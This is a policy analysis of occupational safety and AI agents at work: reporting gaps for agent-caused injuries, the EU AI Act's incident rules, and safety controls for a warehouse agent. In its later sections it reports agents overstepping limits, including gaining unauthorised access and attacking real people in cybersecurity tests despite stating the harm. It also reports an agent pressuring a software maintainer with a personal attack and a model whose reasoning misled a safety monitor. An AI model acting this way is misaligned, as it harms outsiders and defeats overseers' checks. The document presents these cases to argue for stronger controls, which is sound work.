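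The 2018 study covered many more topics, from exoskeletons and brain-controlled equipment to loneliness and counterfeit 3D-printed parts. It described many of these as things that "could" happen, often with a matching benefit, and did not rank them by likelihood. A list that long is almost certain to include some correct predictions, but it is less useful to an inspectorate that has to choose which warehouses to visit.

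### From warning to data to law

In the table below, a warning counts only if it came from one of the official bodies in this section. "Good data" means enough evidence to set a limit or to compare workers' exposure with their health. A rule counts if it binds employers or manufacturers and specifically addresses the technology or practice as a safety matter. General safety duties applied throughout.

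| | Cobots | Algorithmic management | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | November 2005, EU-OSHA's expert forecast | November 2018, EU-OSHA's foresight study | Nothing specific to agents |
| First good data | 2016, body limits in ISO/TS 15066 | 2022, EU-OSHA's survey of workers | None |
| Warning to data | About 10 years | About 3½ years | – |
| First binding rule in the EU | January 2027, Machinery Regulation | December 2026, Platform Work Directive | None |
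| Data to rule | About 11 years | About 4½ years | – |
| Warning to rule | About 21 years | 8 years | – |

Some of the dates mark only partial progress. The 2016 limits describe when contact starts to hurt, and injury studies still cannot reliably separate cobots from other robots. The 2022 survey shows a link but not a cause. Most countries missed the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, and warehouse pickers still have no equivalent EU rule eight years after the warning.

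The Machinery Regulation counts as the first rule on cobots because it requires manufacturers to deal with contact and psychological stress where people and machines share a space. Its 21-year gap was less serious than it looks, because Universal Robots sold its first cobot only in 2008, and manufacturers and integrators had detailed voluntary standards long before the law. Employers had no comparable standard for setting safe targets in picking programs, so the shorter delay on algorithmic management probably did more harm.

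Other governments moved faster on the pace of work. California's quota law took effect in January 2022, just over three years after EU-OSHA's warning. It followed years of complaints from warehouse workers, and there is no sign that the European study influenced it.

### NIOSH's robotics centre

NIOSH issued an alert about robots in 1984 but did not set up its Center for Occupational Robotics Research until 2017. By then its researchers had to consider more than factory arms, and NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* also covers drones, self-driving vehicles, powered exoskeletons and mobile robots.

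NIOSH's work on robots has mostly been practical. Its researcher Larry Layne produced the count of robot deaths that gave the United States its first national picture of how robots kill workers. NIOSH also helped OSHA and the robot industry's trade association update the industrial robot chapter of OSHA's technical manual, which inspectors use. NIOSH's list of emerging risks includes unexpected contact, distraction, and stress from distrusting a robot or fearing for one's job, but it omits the faster pace that robots can impose, which is what Amazon workers most often described.

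On 1 April 2025 the US health department announced mass layoffs, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS reinstates employees at gutted worker safety agency NIOSH*. NIOSH was due to lose at least 900 people, more than 90% of its staff. In May the government brought back 328, some in Morgantown, West Virginia, where NIOSH does much of its safety research (Michigan Public, 2025). A coal miner's lawsuit and pressure from members of Congress, including Republicans, appear to have prompted that decision.

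The government revoked the remaining layoff notices in January 2026. UCSF's *Victory! NIOSH Staff Reinstated!* puts the number of restored positions at about 873, which presumably includes the 328, and reports that Congress then approved $366.8 million for NIOSH for the 2026 financial year. NIOSH has therefore largely kept its funding and posts, but not all of its staff. Many employees at its Spokane laboratory left during nine months of paid leave, according to The Spokesman-Review's *After 9 months of uncertainty, federal workplace safety agency NIOSH brings back*. NIOSH's website still lists the robotics centre as an active programme, but there is no public count of how many of its researchers returned.

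Losing them would also affect enforcement. Occupational Health & Safety's *The Future of OSHA and NIOSH in 2027* (2026) notes that OSHA's rules and inspections depend heavily on NIOSH's research. OSHA already struggles to prove that new hazards are "recognized", and this would be harder without an official body studying them.

### Britain, New South Wales and the ILO

Britain's Health and Safety Executive has its own foresight team, based at its laboratory in Buxton. Three of its staff helped write EU-OSHA's 2018 study, together with a consultancy, so the British and European warnings overlap heavily. The laboratory has also done narrower work, including a 2012 review of the injury criteria proposed for collaborative robots, published four years before ISO's specification. A standards committee can act on a review like this more easily than on a scenario, because it can use the review to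 change a specific limit.

In the early 2020s, the New South Wales government's Centre for Work Health and Safety gave employers a scorecard for AI. It combines Australia's ethical principles for AI with its principles of good work design, and lists risks to workers at each stage, from the first idea to everyday use. Before buying a rostering system, for example, an employer can consider whether it will overload people. The researchers developed the scorecard with businesses that were adopting AI, which makes it practical, but they did not test whether workplaces that use it have fewer injuries. The state's 2026 law on digital work systems covers some of the same risks, though there is no clear evidence that the scorecard led to it.

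The ILO's main contribution, *Revolutionizing health and safety* (April 2025), reviews existing research and policy on robots and automation, monitoring devices, virtual reality, algorithmic management, and new working arrangements such as platform work. It warns of excessive surveillance and work intensification, and says that workers should take part in designing and monitoring new technology. European agencies had been saying this for years, so the report is most useful to countries without an observatory of their own. It acknowledges that EU-OSHA's work informed the research, and one of its reviewers was Emmanuelle Brun, who co-wrote the 2005 forecast and helped manage the 2018 study. This continuity helps preserve knowledge, but it also means that warnings that seem separate can come from the same small group of people.

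### Do observatories only describe?

Critics can fairly say that observatories describe risks but cannot require anyone to act on them. EU-OSHA partly accepts this. Its *Single Programming Document 2026-2028* (2025) sets targets for the work it delivers but none for whether anyone uses that work, because use depends on others. The indicator for use in policy and research had no result yet, though the measurement system was new. The *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* says that EU-OSHA carried out 96% of its planned work that year, but this does not show that workplaces became safer.

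Some of the observatories' work has reached law and guidance, most clearly in OSHA's technical manual, which the NIOSH centre helped to revise. EU-OSHA also advises the European Commission on updating safety legislation, and two recent EU laws match its earlier warnings. The Machinery Regulation addresses stress from working beside machines. Stacey and colleagues had described how safety law depends on an employment relationship that platforms often deny, and the Platform Work Directive addresses that problem. The warnings may have influenced these laws, but the timing does not prove it, because unions, courts and journalists were raising the same problems.

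A published warning can also serve as evidence under existing general duties, but only if it is specific. An official finding that a certain lifting rate injures people would help an inspector much more than a statement that digital technology may increase stress.

### What they say about AI agents

The observatories have said very little about AI agents specifically. The three newest items in EU-OSHA's *Publications by priority area*, its list of work on digitalisation, date from April to June 2026 and cover psychosocial risks and diversity, technology for coping with heat, and the AI Act's effect on AI-driven safety systems. EU-OSHA's 2025 survey of workers covered AI tools in general. According to EPR's *Occupational Disease Prevention, Mental Health, AI, and Climate Change*, the ILO told a European Parliament committee in June 2026 that AI was reshaping work and creating new priorities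 for prevention, but it was speaking about AI as a whole.

The 2018 study by Stacey and colleagues comes closest to an early warning. They noted that software may interact with other software in ways nobody anticipated, and that workers who do not understand a system may not recognise when it goes wrong. They also warned that people who supervise several automated processes at once could be overloaded, while those watching a process that rarely fails could lose concentration. These risks could all apply to someone overseeing a team of agents. But the study was mostly about robots and automated equipment, and it included no figure for how many processes one person can safely supervise.

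EU-OSHA does not plan to fill the gap soon. Its programme for 2026 to 2028 lists 11 projects on data, research and advice, and none is devoted to AI. The only foresight study is on preparedness for climate change, and the agency's three-year campaign on digital work ended in December 2025. Climate change is a serious hazard for outdoor workers, and the agency has limited money. Its surveys and its research on mental health may still pick up some effects of agents, but the surveys can't separate out those effects unless they include questions about agents.

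## Would today's reporting systems notice harm caused by an AI agent at work?

If an AI agent helped to break a worker's foot, the injury would probably reach official records, but no field on the form would show that an agent was involved. Those records would include only some of the strain injuries caused by a faster pace of work, and would mostly miss stress-related breakdowns. The EU's new rules on reporting AI incidents cover more kinds of harm, but they have yet to take effect and depend on somebody suspecting that the software played a part.

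### Three invented cases

The three cases below are invented, and each could happen in the United States, Britain or the EU.

1. An agent that coordinates a warehouse's mobile robots sends one down an aisle where a worker is restacking a shelf. The robot runs over her foot and breaks it. The hospital treats her without admitting her, and she misses six weeks of work.
2. An agent adjusts picking targets every night. Between January and April it raises them from 300 items an hour to 350. From June to September three pickers develop tendonitis in the wrist, and a fourth develops it in the shoulder.
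3. An agent runs the schedules of a home-care company. It messages a coordinator late at night and changes her shifts at short notice. After five months her doctor signs her off work with severe depression.

### What the injury systems would record

| Channel | Broken foot | Tendon injuries | Breakdown | Where the software could appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US injury log | Within 7 days | Cases that need more than first aid | Only with a clinician's opinion | Free text in the incident report |
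| US severe injury report | No, because the hospital did not admit her | No | No | Free text |
| Britain's RIDDOR | Within 10 days | Wrist cases a doctor has diagnosed in writing | No | Free text |
| European accident statistics | Over a year later | No | No | Nowhere |
| Compensation claim | Soon after the injury | Probably, but often disputed | Depends on the country or state | A short description |

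In the United States, most employers with more than ten staff must log work-related injuries that need more than first aid or keep someone off their normal work. They must also record in an incident report what happened and what object directly harmed the worker. For the broken foot, that object is the robot. A manager could mention the agent in the description, but has no particular reason to.

The tendon injuries are easier to miss. OSHA counts massage and cold packs as first aid, so if a picker gets only these treatments at the company's clinic and keeps working normally, the injury never appears in the log. The coordinator's depression counts as work-related only if she chooses to give her employer a qualified clinician's opinion that work caused it.

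In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR) require employers to report most fractures, though a broken toe counts only if the worker cannot do their normal job for more than seven days. Employers must also report tendonitis of the hand or forearm if the work is physically demanding and repetitive. The fourth picker's shoulder injury is therefore not reportable as a disease, although the same targets may have caused it. The Health and Safety Executive's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026), which closed in June, proposed accepting diagnoses from nurses and physiotherapists as well as doctors. This would help with the wrist cases, since pickers with sore wrists often see a physiotherapist first.

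HSE considered making work-related stress a reportable disease but decided against it, because stress is hard to define clearly enough for employers to report it consistently. The objection is reasonable, but as a result HSE would not learn of the coordinator's breakdown through RIDDOR.

RIDDOR already captures little ill health. HSE receives about 1,500 reports of it a year, but estimates from surveys that 679,000 workers a year develop a new illness that they believe work caused or made worse. The gap shows how rarely gradual injuries reach an inspector through RIDDOR, though it doesn't show that employers are breaking the rules, because most of these illnesses are not reportable.

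Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects figures on accidents that cause more than three days' absence. National authorities record the object involved, the worker's activity and what went wrong, using codes that don't cover software that directed the object. The figures exclude injuries that develop over months, because an accident has to be a distinct event. Eurostat collects figures on occupational diseases separately, and these depend on national authorities recognising each case.

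Compensation claims could cover the foot and perhaps the tendons, though an insurer may argue that a picker hurt her wrist at home. Ohio's system, the source of the 1,076 robot-related claims, generally excludes psychological conditions that do not arise from a physical injury. Insurers do have one reason to check whether software contributed to an injury. In many places they can try to recover what they paid from another company that caused it, such as the agent's vendor. That is worth doing for an expensive injury, but not for a claim of a few hundred dollars.

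### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise AI products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts temporary impairment of a part of the body, chronic disease, and psychological disease that impairs day-to-day functioning as serious harm to health. All three cases could meet that test, including the breakdown that RIDDOR leaves out.

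The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days if someone has died. It can send an incomplete report first. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and then the authority. Under the draft's interpretation, the employer has 24 hours to tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's obligations. An employer that built the agent itself may be the provider from the start.

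The harm must also result from an "incident or malfunctioning" of the AI system. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and gives examples such as misclassification, downtime and unexpected behaviour. This description fits an agent that sends a robot down the wrong aisle. But the picking agent raised output, as the warehouse intended. Under the draft's wording, the agent's provider could reasonably conclude that there was no incident to report, even if many pickers were hurt.

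Causation is another obstacle. The draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not, or would likely not, have occurred without it. Suppose the old target would have led to six cases of tendonitis and the agent's new one leads to nine. The agent caused three of the nine, so the chance that it caused any particular worker's injury is one in three. The draft mentions both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" as tests. Under the second, none of the nine injuries would be reportable, because the agent would have to more than double the risk for any to qualify.

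The draft also excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors. A vendor could argue that the warehouse drew its map wrongly or that a manager ignored a fatigue warning. These arguments may be correct, but the vendor makes the first decision about whether to report.

### Which agents the duty covers, and from when

The agent that sets picking targets is probably high-risk, because it uses workers' performance to manage them. The scheduling agent is high-risk only if it evaluates workers or allocates work based on their individual behaviour or traits. Article 73 probably does not cover the robot coordinator, because the European Union moved machinery to the part of the Act where that article does not apply.

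The European Commission must write an equivalent duty into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Even then, the robot coordinator may not count as a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and the recitals exclude systems intended solely for performance optimisation or automation. But the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which seems to describe an agent that drives a robot over someone's foot. Manufacturers and authorities will have to decide which reading applies.

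The starting date is also unclear. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which announced the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the expected start of the duty. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but set no new starting date for Article 73, which is in a different chapter. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for employment systems. This is the practical reading, since a duty on providers of high-risk systems has little effect until the law says which systems are high-risk.

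Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. It is still unclear which incidents the duty covers. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

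### Databases built from the news

Voluntary databases have wider definitions. The OECD counts any injury caused directly or indirectly by the use of an AI system, as well as breaches of labour rights. It classes events that could have caused harm as AI hazards. All three cases would qualify.

But these cases might never be entered. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news articles. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts public submissions that editors review, and most of its entries rely on press reports. One of its earliest entries concerns a 2018 accident in which a machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Journalists would rarely report a broken foot or four sore tendons. The databases can show which kinds of AI failure attract attention, but not how often agents hurt workers.

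### Two systems with no link between them

After the robot accident, the employer reports a fracture to the safety regulator. If Article 73 applied, the vendor would report an AI failure to a market surveillance authority. Nothing would connect the two reports, because they share no case number and neither authority has a general duty to inform the other. The Commission's draft covers overlaps with rules on infrastructure, cybersecurity, finance, personal data and medical devices, but not with workplace accident reporting.

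Reports about many agents would take an even longer route. If the same company makes both the agent and the underlying model, it generally reports to the AI Office, which passes the information to the country where the company or its representative is based. A report about an injury in Poland could therefore end up in Ireland without reaching a Polish labour inspector.

Investigators could look for cases afterwards by searching the accident descriptions. Schoonover and colleagues describe how Washington State finds robot injuries by searching for keywords and reading inspectors' reports. This method would probably find the broken foot, since the description is likely to include the word "robot". "Agent" is a poor search term because injury records also use it for cleaning chemicals, infections and ticket sellers. No keyword would find the tendon injuries if the employer never realised that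 the agent had raised the target.

Britain's experience with silicosis, an incurable lung disease, shows how a reporting system can miss a hazard. In 2013 Britain cut its list of reportable diseases from 47 to six, plus broader categories for cancers and infections, and silicosis was among those removed. Cases later appeared among people who cut engineered-stone worktops. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) learned of them mainly from an anonymised scheme for doctors, which cannot identify the workplace, and from coroners, who write to it after a death. HSE now wants to make silicosis reportable again.

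### A question about software on the injury form

The simplest remedy would be to ask employers whether software directed the machine or set the pace of work. The question should say "software" rather than "AI", because many employers do not know which of their programs use AI. It should also allow "don't know" as an answer.

According to HSE, a RIDDOR report takes about 23.5 minutes and costs a business £12.16, or 52 pence a minute. Employers sent 94,632 reports in 2024/25, so a question that took one minute would cost them about £49,000 a year. Learning about new rules costs more. HSE puts that cost at about £46 million for its whole package of reforms, so adding the question to that package would be much cheaper than changing the form again later.

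HSE wants the form to have fewer questions, because long forms discourage reporting. It also proposes prompts encouraging people to use certain keywords when they describe an accident. These could include a prompt to mention any software involved, which would not add a question. The answers would still be incomplete, since the person filling in the form may not know why the robot changed course, or may fear being blamed.

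Some employers might let their own systems write the report. HSE accepted automatic reports until 2022, when about 10% of injury reports arrived that way, and it is considering a replacement. Such a system could add the agent's name and software version with almost no extra work. But a person should check any account an agent writes of an accident it helped cause.

### Keeping the agent's records

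A form filled in after an accident cannot show that a target rose five months earlier, so an investigator needs the agent's records. The AI Act will require employers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that is too short for the second case. The warehouse could delete the January records in July, before the last pickers saw a doctor. Keeping logs for two or three years would let investigators compare injuries before and after each change.

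The usual objections to keeping such records are privacy and cost. France's data protection authority objected when Amazon kept detailed data on individual workers for 31 days. But an investigator mainly needs the agent's decisions, such as the target for each job, the date it changed and the software version. A warehouse with 50 jobs and one target per job per day would produce 18,250 entries a year, a small file that need not name any workers. The records of an agent that sends personal messages are more sensitive and would need tighter limits on who can read them.

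A vendor's repairs can also destroy evidence. Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files among the alterations to consider. Vendors that update their agents every few weeks would need to keep a copy of the earlier version and its settings, so that they could fix a dangerous fault quickly while preserving the evidence.

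### Near misses and vendors

RIDDOR requires employers to report certain "dangerous occurrences" even if nobody is hurt. HSE proposes adding tunnelling incidents, falling objects, overturned construction plant and the sudden release of coiled pipe to the list, but no entries for robots or software. A new entry could cover a driverless machine that enters a space where a person is working and could have killed or seriously injured them. Each report costs businesses and regulators about £31 in total, so 500 reports a year would cost roughly £15,000.

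A near-miss rule would be difficult to word. If it covered every unexpected stop, regulators would receive thousands of useless reports, and 8.2% of RIDDOR reports already fail to qualify. If it depended on judgement, employers could avoid reporting, as HSE says duty holders often do with diving incidents by using the phrase "significant risk". The rule would also do little for the pickers or the coordinator, who were harmed gradually.

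Duties on vendors could help most with gradual harm. Four tendon injuries at one warehouse may look like bad luck, but a vendor whose agent raised targets at 50 warehouses could see a pattern. The vendor would need injury figures from its customers, who may hesitate to share them because they could be used against them in court. Combining the figures for each job would reduce that risk. In return, the vendor could be required to warn every customer when one site reports a problem, much as a manufacturer does when it finds a faulty machine.

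Market surveillance authorities and labour inspectorates could also share reports. Market surveillance authorities must already inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights when they receive a report about those rights. They could likewise be required to inform labour inspectorates when a worker is hurt, and inspectorates could send them injury reports that mention software. Inspectorates would need staff who can interpret the reports, and vendors would want their trade secrets protected. The European Commission has promised to explain how Article 73 fits with other reporting rules and still has to write the version for machinery, so it could add this exchange of reports before either duty takes effect.

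## Which methods of workplace safety carry over to AI agents?

Injury records will rarely show that an AI agent contributed to an injury, so employers have to control the risk beforehand. Much of what they already do with machines also works for agents. The employer stays responsible, assesses the agent in the job it will do, reassesses it after a change, and lets workers and inspectors see how it operates. Methods that depend on predictable behaviour, such as reliability ratings, work better on the equipment and software around an agent than on the agent itself.

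### What agents do at work in late 2026

The best-documented use of agents is writing software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied who makes the decisions when people use its coding agent, and noted that leading models can finish software tasks that would take a person hours. Someone then has to check hours' worth of code in much less time. AI developers also use agents internally, and the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks of those agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

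There is less evidence on agents that direct staff or equipment. In October 2025 Amazon announced Project Eluna, a system that monitors a warehouse and recommends where managers should move people before a bottleneck forms. Earlier that year it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates the routes of its warehouse robots. Amazon expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. Neither system has full control of a shift, because Eluna only advises managers and DeepFleet directs only machines.

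Surveys do not separate agents from other software. EU-OSHA's *Artificial intelligence and workplace safety and health* cites 2022 figures in which 30% of EU workers said their organisation used digital devices to organise work, and 25% said technology supervised or monitored them. Only 5% used machines or robots with AI. These figures predate most agents, but they show that many workplaces already had systems an agent could take over.

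Agents can also harm people who never agreed to work with them. Anthropic describes an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into reversing the decision. If a colleague had done this, a safety officer would call it a psychosocial hazard.

### The load of supervising an agent

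An agent can injure a picker by setting too high a work rate. It can also overload or bore the manager who has to watch it. Adding human checks to reduce the first risk can increase the second.

EU-OSHA warns that people who rely too much on automation lose track of what is happening around them and become less vigilant, which could lead to fatal mistakes. They may also lose skills or the motivation to maintain them. OHS Reps' *EU-OSHA warns of A.I. risks in workplace safety* adds that learning a new system increases mental workload and that correcting an automated one can be frustrating. EU-OSHA also notes that when AI takes over the work of middle managers, staff lose contact with their former managers, which increases stress.

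Suppose an agent proposes 60 staff moves an hour, and a shift manager needs 45 seconds per move to check the person's hours worked, training and any medical restrictions. Checking all 60 would take 45 minutes. A manager who can spare only 15 minutes has 15 seconds for each move. If 59 of the 60 are fine, the manager will soon approve them out of habit. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a clock-like display for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour.

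The warehouse could send the manager only the moves that matter most, such as those into heavy lifting or a worker's third move in a shift. If these were a tenth of all moves, the manager would have six to check each hour, which would take under five minutes. The warehouse would then need another way to catch mistakes in the other 54.

EU-OSHA recommends a "human in command" approach. That works only if the person in command has the time, information and authority to overrule the agent, and can still do the job without it. A warehouse could have managers plan one shift a month by hand so they keep the skill.

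### A warehouse agent and its hazards

Suppose a warehouse with 80 pickers and 40 mobile robots gives an agent the goal of getting each day's orders onto the trucks by 6 pm. The agent can set picking rates, move people between stations and dispatch robots. On a busy day, it is behind schedule at 3 pm, so it raises the picking target from 300 items an hour to 350, moves ten packers to picking, and sends robots through an aisle where people are restocking shelves.

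| What the agent does | Hazards | What its data may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the picking rate | Strain injuries, skipped safety steps, stress | Soreness that nobody has reported |
| Moves staff | More work for muscles that are already tired, tasks without training, loss of control over the day | Which movements the last job required, or a medical restriction held in another system |
| Dispatches robots | Collisions, blocked walkways, a faster pace because shelves arrive sooner | Someone kneeling behind a pallet |

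The hazards can also combine, and Safe Work Australia tells employers to consider this. The ten packers do not know the aisles, they are hurrying to meet a new target, and more robots than usual are passing. Separate assessments of the rate, the roster and the robots could each find an acceptable risk and miss the risk from all three together.

The assessment should also cover the goal the agent is given. An agent that has to meet a fixed deadline with a fixed number of people can do little except make them work faster. If the warehouse lets it hold low-priority orders until the next day, it has another way to handle a busy afternoon.

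### Putting the controls in order

The hierarchy of controls was written for physical hazards, but its order also suits AI agents. The first controls in the table work regardless of what the agent does, while the later ones depend more and more on someone following a rule.

| Level | Picking rates | Staff moves | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The agent has no authority over rates | The agent cannot move anyone into heavy lifting | Robots stay out of aisles while people restock |
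| Substitution | A fixed rate that staff can read and challenge | A set rotation that alternates muscle groups | Conventional routing software with fixed paths |
| Engineering | The scanner system rejects any rate above a cap | The rostering system blocks jobs a worker is not trained for | Each robot's own sensors and safety circuit stop it near people |
| Administrative | A manager approves increases, and the agent has written instructions | A manager reviews unusual moves | Staff follow a procedure before entering an aisle |
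| Protective equipment | Little help | Gloves for rough goods | Safety shoes |

The warehouse loses little by not letting the agent set picking rates, because it can still use the agent to plan routes and balance staff. But this doesn't remove the hazard completely. If the agent moves ten of the 80 pickers elsewhere and the number of orders stays the same, the remaining 70 each have to pick 14% more to finish on time. The warehouse therefore needs to cap each person's workload as well as restrict who sets the official target.

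The hourly cap needs to be paired with a cap for the whole shift. Suppose human supervisors varied the target through the day, averaging 290 items an hour, or 2,610 over nine working hours. The warehouse then introduces an agent with a cap of 320 an hour. If the agent keeps everyone at the cap, each picker handles 2,880 items, 10% more than before. A second cap of 2,600 items a shift would prevent this. Neither cap accounts for weight, so an agent could still give one person all the heavy goods.

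An engineering control must also be one the agent can't change. If the agent has permission to edit the scanner settings, it can raise the cap. In 2025 Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun tested AgentSpec, which checks an agent's planned actions against human-written rules and blocks those that break them. It prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all the hazardous actions in tasks with simulated household robots. Preventing 90% is good for software that has to interpret code, but a numerical cap on a scanner is much simpler and should do better.

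Employers should then test the control. OSHA's lockout standard requires workers to verify that a machine is isolated after they lock off the power, because they may have locked the wrong switch. The same step would have helped in four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. At the warehouse, someone should try to set a rate of 400 from the agent's own account and confirm that the system rejects it.

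### Why written instructions rank low

An instruction telling an agent not to overwork people, like a written procedure for staff, works only if it is followed. Evidence from a more dangerous setting suggests that agents do not always follow their instructions.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that some agents had gone beyond a cybersecurity test and acted against real people. It later replayed the situation in simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, that its target was a real person did not lower its attack rate. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.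 Models from other companies gave similar results.

Anthropic's experiments on its own incidents had more mixed results. Making it clearer that the setting was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Instructions therefore help with some models, and they take very little effort to write.

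These tests are weak evidence of how often a warehouse agent would ignore an instruction, because the researchers had switched off the usual safeguards and asked the models to solve hacking exercises. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. But the tests show that an agent can have the relevant information, state the danger correctly when asked, and still pursue its task, which is enough reason not to rely on an instruction alone to prevent a harmful picking rate.

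AISI drew a similar conclusion about its own work, stating that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Its cybersecurity tests used to include internet access by default but no longer do, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The hierarchy ranks this kind of change near the top.

### Methods that carry over

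**The employer stays responsible.** An employer that buys an agent decides what the agent may do, so the employer should answer for the result, as it would for a press or an outside safety consultant. Suppliers have separate duties. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models even when outsiders evaluate them. Safe Work Australia requires businesses with overlapping duties to consult and coordinate. A warehouse and the agency that supplies its pickers would both need to know how the AI agent moves people.

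This principle does not always protect people who are not employees. The American general duty clause would not have protected the matplotlib maintainer from someone else's agent. British law also covers people affected by the way a business operates, but a regulator would first have to find a business that ran the agent.

Under the ISO robot standard, only the finished application can make a collaborative robot task safe, and this approach suits AI agents well. The same model might draft a roster for a manager at one warehouse and impose one on staff at another. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to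 Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that better software for connecting a model to its tools could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so evaluators who test only the model may miss the software's effect.

A supplier's test results are therefore a starting point for the warehouse, like the force data for a robot arm. They can't show whether the agent has information on which aisles people are restocking.

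**Changes trigger reassessment.** Replacing a robot's gripper calls for a new risk assessment, and so does replacing the model behind an agent, because models can behave differently in the same setting. UK AISI ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents went out of bounds in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and in one of the other 79. When Anthropic later replicated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

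For the warehouse, a change to any of the following should count:

- the model, or the software that connects it to tools
- the agent's instructions or goal
- its permissions, such as new access to disciplinary records
- the data it receives, including a new type of scanner
- the work itself, such as heavier goods or a longer shift

The employer also needs a regular review, because problems can appear even when nothing has changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before it let staff use a new model widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use. The institute recommends introducing agents in stages, monitoring them live and renewing their authorisation periodically. The warehouse could start with one team of ten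 pickers and limit the agent to making recommendations for a month.

**Workers and inspectors get access.** Incidents involving agents can be easier to investigate than those involving machines. Nobody can rerun a press accident with the operator's hand in a different place, but researchers can restart an agent from a point in its records, change one piece of information and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic and AISI have both done this. An inspector with the warehouse agent's records could test what rate it would have set if the deadline had been 8 pm instead of 6 pm.

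Investigators should start with the rates, moves and routes the agent ordered, because its own explanation is weaker evidence. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of an exercise. It later withdrew that claim, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had stated.

The volume of records is also a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and missed a batch that contained a fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million, and an automated scan left 9.2 million for another AI model to examine more closely. Anyone inspecting an agent would therefore need the employer's help to find the relevant entries. The New South Wales Act would let union officials require that help.

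### Methods that carry over only in part

**Numerical limits.** Limits on contact force work because bruising depends on force, pressure and the body part, not on who made the robot. A limit on an agent's conduct, such as 100 decisions an hour, has no such link to harm, since a single decision could raise everyone's target while a thousand route changes could be harmless. The limits should therefore apply to workers' conditions, such as items per shift, weight per lift, minutes of rest and changes of station. It is still difficult to prove that a pace is hazardous, but an employer can set a cautious cap without waiting for a court to decide what pace causes injury.

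**Reliability ratings.** Engineers rate a safety circuit from the failure rates of its parts, its ability to detect faults, and backup channels that are unlikely to fail at the same time. No comparable data exist for the parts of an AI model. An employer could try to rate an agent by testing alone, using the robot standard's limit of fewer than 4.43 dangerous failures in ten million hours. If an agent runs for n hours without a dangerous error, the employer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per hour. Showing that the agent meets the standard's limit would take about 6.8 million hours, or 773 years, without a dangerous error.

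A thousand copies could accumulate those hours in about nine months, but only if the supplier left the model unchanged. The copies would also share weaknesses, so one unusual situation could make them all fail together.

Backup checks have a similar problem if they use similar software. Anthropic tried monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the setting as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A backup for the warehouse agent should be as different from the agent as possible, such as a scanner that compares one number with another, whose result an argument cannot change.

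The rating should therefore apply to the cap and the robots' safety circuits. The employer can then assume the agent will sometimes be wrong and check that no single error gets past both the cap and a person.

When an agent stops, the work it has already ordered continues. In a warehouse, for example, pickers may still have a target of 350 on their scanners, ten packers may be at unfamiliar stations, and some robots may be blocking an aisle. Stopping an agent is therefore more like cutting the power to a standing humanoid robot, which can fall, than to a wheeled one. Someone has to decide beforehand what state is safe to stop in.

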